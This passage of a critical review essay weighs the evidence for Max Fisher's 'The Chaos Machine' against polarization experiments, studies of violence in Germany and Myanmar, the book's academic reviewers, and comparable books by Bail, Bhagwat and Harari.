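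Williams points out that American polarization began to rise decades before Facebook, as the parties realigned over civil rights and, later, partisan radio and cable news spread. Between 1996 and 2016, polarization rose most among older people, who used social media least. In a comparison of twelve developed countries over four decades, affective polarization fell in half of them, including while social media was spreading. This is strong evidence that social media isn't the only cause of polarization, but weaker evidence against Fisher, who doesn't claim that it is.

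A 2020 experiment that Williams describes counts more strongly against Fisher. Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, who helped run the experiment Fisher cites on leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterms, also led this much larger one. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom left for six weeks before the presidential election. This time, leaving had close to zero effect on polarization. Both the election and Facebook were different in 2020, but Fisher's estimate that everyone might be "50 percent more polarized" now looks far too high.

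Brendan Nyhan, who worked on several of these studies, suggests that people find such results surprising because social media makes the worst of American politics visible, and they draw a mistaken inference from seeing it there (interview, Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, *Brendan Nyhan Part 2*).

The best reply to Williams is that experiments on individuals miss what platforms do to a whole society. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, argues that even Meta's huge experiments could not change the platforms' history or their effects on the people who produce content. Someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among politicians, journalists and friends who have spent years adapting to it. Nathan Witkin, who wrote a direct response to Williams, develops a similar idea at length in *The Leviathan, the Hand, and the Maelstrom* (arachnemag). He treats social media as a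 new institution, a market in which people compete for attention, and thinks it is weakening older ones such as the press and local civic life.

One reader commenting on Witkin's response at arachnemag liked his theory of "elite radicalization". Williams himself allows for an effect on elites. He finds little evidence that ordinary Americans believe more conspiracy theories than they used to, but says that such beliefs now matter far more among political leaders. An experiment on ordinary users wouldn't detect a change in politicians. But this reply is nearly as hard to test as the claim it defends.

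Williams also asks why the problems are worse on the right if everyone gets the same algorithm. One possible answer, at least on X, is that a single algorithm can promote one side's posts more than the other's. In their experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted traditional news media.

### Violence

An experiment that finds no average change in attitudes can still miss a serious harm. Suppose a platform has two billion users, and its recommendations make one in a thousand more hostile to some minority by 50 points on a 100-point scale, while everyone else stays the same. Two million people would become far more hostile, but the average would rise by only 0.05 points. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which would be 3 points if the standard deviation were 25, or sixty times the average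 change in this example. An experiment with 20,000 people would include about 20 of the susceptible users, and ordinary variation among the other participants would hide the change in them.

The arithmetic shows that such an effect could go unnoticed, but it gives no reason to think the effect exists. This possibility matters here because a small part of the population can cause a riot, while the American experiments measured averages.

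The experiments provide little evidence about countries like Myanmar and Sri Lanka for other reasons too. Americans get much of their political news from television, whereas many people in Myanmar thought Facebook was the internet. In 2020 Meta was using fact-checkers and emergency measures to protect an American election, while Sri Lanka's government had struggled to get Facebook's attention. A false rumour is more likely to end in an attack where courts and police are weak or take sides. The experiments also changed only individual users' feeds, and giving one villager a calmer feed would do little if the neighbours were still reading that strangers had come to steal children.

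Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to see whether a feed causes riots, so they look for natural experiments, chance events that resemble one. According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), these studies fairly consistently link social media to more hate crime, lower trust and more polarization, while randomized experiments tend to find small effects or none. The results may differ partly because a chance event can affect a whole town at once.

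The best-known study on violence is Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz's work on more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017, which appears to be the German research that Harvey dismissed as correlation. They found that in weeks with more posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, attacks rose more in towns with heavier Facebook use. This link weakened sharply during internet and Facebook outages. The Facebook outages help answer the objection that an internet failure also cuts off other online services.

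Critics have attacked how the two economists measured Facebook use. Facebook publishes no figures for individual towns, so they relied partly on how many local people followed the AfD's page and partly on how many interacted with Nutella's German page. Towns with many AfD followers may simply contain more people hostile to refugees, and interaction with Nutella's page is a questionable measure of how much everyone else uses Facebook. The outages make it harder to attribute the whole pattern to local attitudes, because those don't change when a town's connection fails. The study covers hostile posts that reach people on Facebook by any route, so it doesn't measure how much the recommendation algorithm added. It supports Fisher's claim about amplification but doesn't address his claim that platforms create new hatreds.

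The main evidence on Myanmar comes from investigators. The United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for people spreading hatred of the Rohingya, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. It did not estimate how much of the violence resulted from this, and called for an independent examination of the question. Amnesty International went further in September 2022, a few weeks after Fisher's book appeared. It concluded from leaked company documents and interviews with Rohingya refugees that Meta's algorithms had amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses they suffered.

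Both investigations support Fisher's claim that the companies failed to act, and Amnesty's also supports his claim about amplification. Neither could establish what would have happened without Facebook. Myanmar's army planned and led the 2017 attacks, and it had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before most people in the country owned a phone.

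## Academic reviews and the book's place among others

Academic reviewers mostly did not address these questions of cause. Four of them, writing between 2022 and 2025, summarize Fisher's evidence and accept it without checking the studies he relies on. They work in philosophy, public administration, history and museum studies, which may be why they say so little about how researchers measure recommendation algorithms. Harvey, writing for a small website, checked more of Fisher's sources than all four combined. Van Damme (2023) also reviewed the book, in a four-page piece for a Dutch-language communication journal titled *Max Fischer (2022). The chaos machine*, which misspells Fisher's name.

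### What the academics valued

C. S. Schreiner, of the University of Guam, found the YouTube chapters the most astonishing. He had never joined a social network and thought of YouTube as a place for old films and advice on fixing taps, but Fisher convinced him that it is the main source of rabbit holes. Schreiner applies this to his own classroom, where male students who admired the psychologist Jordan Peterson also tended to support Trump, Joe Rogan and the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones. He could see no intellectual connection between these men, and concludes that YouTube's software had grouped them. He may be right, but he also mentions their shared "strident and opportunistic conservatism", and a student who liked that could have found all of them without YouTube's recommendations. Chen and colleagues needed browser logs to begin separating these explanations.

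Eleanor Glor reviewed the book for The Innovation Journal, which she edits. She credits Fisher with bringing together arguments that scholars and former employees had made separately, and finds him convincing. She also says he answers the people who dispute his claims, though she doesn't name any of them or describe a reply. She identifies the companies' ideology as libertarianism, a name she says Fisher never gives it. She calls the companies' actions "the root cause" of rising partisanship and bigotry, yet two pages later she reports Fisher's concession that the extremism of 2020 had causes outside social media.

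Schreiner and Glor make the companies sound more calculating than Fisher does. Schreiner writes that YouTube "deliberately radicalizes users", and Glor writes that social media "deliberately pointed readers" towards extremes. In a passage quoted on the self-development site Heroic, Fisher writes that the platforms arrived at the recruitment methods of extremists "however unintentionally". He accuses Facebook's executives of keeping the software running after their own researchers had warned them, which is a serious charge but a different one from setting out to make extremists.

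### Checking the reviews against the book

Schreiner describes a "Zika vaccine controversy" in Brazil, in which radicals made mothers doubt the vaccine's safety. No licensed Zika vaccine existed, and the patients in Fisher's reporting were refusing other vaccines because YouTube videos blamed those vaccines for Zika. The index of the Brazilian edition, *A máquina do caos* (Fisher, 2023), lists the subject as conspiracy theories about the virus, with the longest discussion on pages 366 to 374. Miller correctly describes doctors fighting both the virus and parents who had turned against vaccines. Schreiner's version makes the parents sound more reasonable than they were, since hesitating over a new vaccine is easier to understand than blaming existing ones for a disease that mosquitoes carry.

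Glor says that civil wars "broke out" in Myanmar and Sri Lanka. Sri Lanka's civil war ended in 2009, and Fisher reported on the 2018 riots there. She also dates Trump's second inauguration to 6 January 2025, two weeks early, and says Facebook then cancelled its moderation. Meta had announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules, but it kept removing posts. The last two errors concern events after the book and don't affect her account of it.

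The Brazilian reviews are less reliable guides to what the book contains. Pereira, in *A construção da desinformação e o papel das redes sociais na sociedade* (2023), presents it as a study of international conflict and recommends it to students and researchers. He says the first four chapters outline "the concept of chaos" in such conflicts, and the last four offer proposals, including regulation. The contents page suggests otherwise. The first four chapters are "Trapped in the Casino", "Everything Is Gamergate", "Opening the Portal" and "Tyranny of Cousins", and the last four run from "The Rabbit Hole" to "Infodemic", which covers misinformation during the pandemic. Schreiner makes the opposite mistake when he says that Fisher's task is "reporting problems and not prescribing solutions", because Fisher prescribes one at the end.

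Freitas (2025), in *Redes sociais, Ciência da Informação e Museologia*, quotes two sentences as Fisher's that are probably Pereira's. One says that algorithms "choose" whatever form will secure most attention and engagement, and the other that digital tools create an environment favourable to false news. Freitas cites pages 100 and 101 of the Brazilian edition, but both quotations closely match sentences in Pereira's review, on pages 100 and 101 of the journal that published it. Freitas also attaches the first to the story of a mother looking up vaccines, which Pereira places in the book's opening chapter, whereas page 100 of the book is in the third. Other quotations in Freitas's review do match Fisher's text, including one from the prologue about the pull of social media on "our psychology and our identity".

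Freitas is more useful when he applies the book to his own field. He argues that museums increasingly depend on social media to reach the public, so they too have to compete for quick engagement. He wants museums to tell stories that last longer than a feed allows, and information scientists to press for clearer rules on how platforms rank what people see.

### The converted and the individual mind

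Schreiner has two objections of his own. He thinks Fisher is "preaching to the choir", though he doesn't blame him for it, because the people who most need the book will never read it. That is probably true of committed conspiracy theorists, but Fisher's remedy depends on companies and legislators, not on converting those people. Readers who already worry about social media can also act on what they learn. The Heroic writer, who had already seen a documentary on the subject, was so alarmed by the chapter on rabbit holes that he applied Fisher's remedy himself, turning off autoplay and removing recommended videos on every computer in the house.

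Schreiner's deeper objection is that Fisher neglects the individual. He draws on Søren Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher, who thought that most people are afraid of being separate individuals and that becoming one takes solitude. Citing Maryanne Wolf, who writes about reading and the brain, Schreiner also argues that slow reading builds independent judgment while social media weakens it. He in effect answers Shaw's question about what protects people from manipulation, but offers no evidence that keen readers resist it better.

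One of his examples weakens his argument. He attributes the Harry Potter craze partly to "liking" on social media, but the last of the seven novels came out in 2007, when Facebook had been open to the general public for less than a year and had no like button. Millions of people wanted the same book at the same time without a recommendation algorithm.

### A single line

Miller says that diagnosing the technology giants' influence has become "practically a genre", and that parts of Fisher's argument will be familiar to readers of three earlier books. Tim Wu's *The Attention Merchants* is a history of businesses that capture attention and sell it to advertisers, starting with the cheap newspapers of the nineteenth century. In *The Net Delusion*, Evgeny Morozov argued against the hope that the internet would bring down dictators, since they could use it too. Andrew Keen's *The Internet Is Not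 the Answer* is largely about wealth and jobs. Miller thinks Fisher goes further by drawing "a single line" from the harvesting of attention, through recommendation algorithms, to radicalization. Wu covers the start of that line and Morozov touches on its political end, and Fisher uses the algorithm to connect them.

The same clarity invites the charge that he blames a single cause. Readers who follow his argument from advertising to a massacre see the army, the politicians and the older hatreds only as background. Miller's summary of Myanmar shows how easily this happens. He writes that communal tensions "flamed into genocide" in 2012, when the government lifted media restrictions. But the genocide Fisher describes came in 2017, and the end of censorship freed newspapers as well as Facebook users. A long argument also becomes less certain with each step. A reader who is 80 percent sure of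 each of four steps, and thinks they are independent of one another, should be only about 41 percent sure that all four are true, however smoothly one leads to the next.

Schreiner compares Fisher with the more philosophical critics Nicholas Carr, Jaron Lanier and the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who in his view all expose digital freedom as an illusion. He thinks they overlook the news media scholar Rasmus Nielsen's point that most digital technology was never meant to serve democracy. Nielsen contrasts the billions spent every year on electronic commerce with the "few millions now and then" spent on electronic democracy. Schreiner says Stiegler offers a remedy that Fisher never envisions. Stiegler wanted to repurpose the same technologies to help people develop as individuals, and to treat attention as a human resource that companies shouldn't exhaust. His remedy is more ambitious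 than turning off an algorithm, but much vaguer about what an engineer should do.

Freitas considers *Infocracy*, by the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, the closest comparison to Fisher's book. He treats the two as complementary, with Fisher investigating cases and Han supplying the theory. Han describes a "regime of information" that needs no physical force because people expose themselves willingly. Han also thinks that digital life has abolished the distinction between truth and lies, which is a stronger claim than that lies spread. Freitas doesn't discuss a difference between the books that matters for the remedy. Fisher describes users as largely steered by software they can't see, whereas Han thinks people cooperate in their own domination. If Han is right, they may continue to do so after the software changes.

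### Bail's prism and Bhagwat's mirror

In *Breaking the Social Media Prism* (2021), published a year before Fisher's book, the Duke University sociologist Chris Bail puts more of the blame on users than Fisher does. Chauchard's September 2021 review, *Dans le miroir des réseaux sociaux*, describes the book's central experiment. Bail's team got Republicans and Democrats on Twitter to follow accounts that relayed views from the other side. After a month the participants had become more extreme instead of more tolerant, although the published results were clear only for Republicans. Breaking people out of an "echo chamber", where they hear only their own side, may therefore polarize them further.

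Bail argues that people use social media to work on their image and find out what others think of them. Moderates dislike the hostility and post little, so a small number of extremists dominate. Everyone else then mistakes the extremists for typical members of the other side and dislikes that side more. He also concludes that Twitter and YouTube lead very few people into radical ideologies. Chauchard admires the evidence but points out that it comes almost entirely from American Twitter, and that Bail ignores Fox News and the Republican Party's own move to the right.

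Fisher describes a similar group of loud users, whom he calls "superposters". He builds on the psychologist Betsy Levy Paluck's research on school bullying, which Harvey accused him of misreading. Paluck found that disciplinary reports fell by 30 percent once a few influential students spoke out. People take their idea of what is normal from a few prominent peers, and Fisher argues that Facebook's software determines who is prominent there. Bail argues that the loudest users become prominent largely because others keep quiet.

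If Fisher is right, replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed should make the feed calmer, but if Bail is right, it would still contain mostly what the angriest people wrote. Meta's experiment with a chronological feed found no change in polarization. That result fits Bail's account slightly better than Fisher's, but it fits just as well with the view that feeds matter little.

But Bail doesn't think the platforms are harmless. His team built one called DiscussIt, where people argued anonymously with a member of the other party without knowing that person's affiliation, and most came away thinking better of that party. Chauchard concludes from this that the problem is how platforms work today, not that they exist, a view close to Fisher's.

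In *Killing the Messenger*, the American law professor Ashutosh Bhagwat concedes much less. He argues that critics credit social media with "almost magical properties" and that the ills they describe are older than the platforms. Like Williams, he uses American polarization as an example, and he thinks Fox News, founded in 1996, did more than social media to accelerate it. Social media became a major force only when smartphones spread after about 2010, and he finds it hard to believe that it could have transformed American society by the 2016 election. Like Nyhan, he thinks people see these problems on social media and wrongly conclude that it causes them, when it is only "the primary mirror in which we see ourselves". Bail would disagree with that comparison, since he argues that social media distorts what people see.

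Bhagwat's introduction names the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, but not Fisher, among the critics he has in mind. His point about timing is a good argument against the claim that Facebook created American polarization. He is less consistent about how much the platforms made things worse. Early on he says that "no one really knows", but by the end he is sure that they have amplified the problems modestly at best. The examples in his introduction are also American, so they offer little evidence about places where the phone, Facebook and the internet arrived together.

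He places the alarm in a long history of panics over new media, from printing to films and comic books. But he grants that the Catholic Church was right to worry about printing, given what followed in the Reformation. He also suspects journalists and politicians of resenting the loss of their power as gatekeepers. Fisher, a New York Times reporter, could share that resentment, but it wouldn't make his criticism false.

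### Harari and Myanmar

Bhagwat likens social media to the printing press, but the historian Yuval Noah Harari devotes a chapter of *Nexus* (2024) to how computers differ from a press, which can't decide what to print. His larger fear is of artificial intelligence escaping human control, and the prologue retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. Harari presents Myanmar as a case where this loss of control has already begun.

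Facebook admitted that it wasn't doing enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. In *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, an extract from his book, Harari objects that this admission puts most of the blame on users and ignores what the algorithms did. He contrasts Wirathu, a monk who preached against Muslims, with Vithuddha, an abbot who sheltered more than 800 of them from a mob. He writes that in the contest for attention between such men, "the algorithms were the kingmakers". He argues that they could have recommended sermons on compassion, but "they decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

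Harari does refer to *The Chaos Machine* in *Nexus*, which is how the Heroic writer came to read it. But the extract on Myanmar doesn't name Fisher, and the case was already well known. Two other Times reporters, Frenkel and Kang, had covered it in 2021 in *Facebook's role in the genocide in Myanmar*, an extract from their book *An Ugly Truth*. Harari also goes further than Fisher, who describes software that pursues a target without understanding the results, by describing software that makes choices. The software would have promoted the sermons if they had held people's attention better, and people at Facebook had made attention the target.

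James Ball (2024) made much the same criticism in *Is now the most exciting point in human history?*, published in The Spectator. He says experts generally give Facebook a smaller part in the massacres than Harari does. He adds that Facebook's refusal to change its recommendations or hire enough moderators was a human decision, and thinks Harari builds a whole dystopian future on this weak foundation. Fisher is closer to Ball here, since much of *The Chaos Machine* covers warnings that executives ignored.

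Other reviewers of *Nexus* accepted the story. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* repeats it as an example of how the pursuit of engagement lets "angry nonsense" crowd out moderate discussion. Tasmanian Times' *'Nexus', by Yuval Noah Harari* puts it more strongly than Harari's extract, saying that Facebook promoted propaganda, citizens then killed or drove out the Rohingya, and "it was the algorithm – dumb AI – that caused the slaughter". This version does not mention the army, though Miller opens his review with a sentence from Fisher's book that describes soldiers throwing babies into fires.
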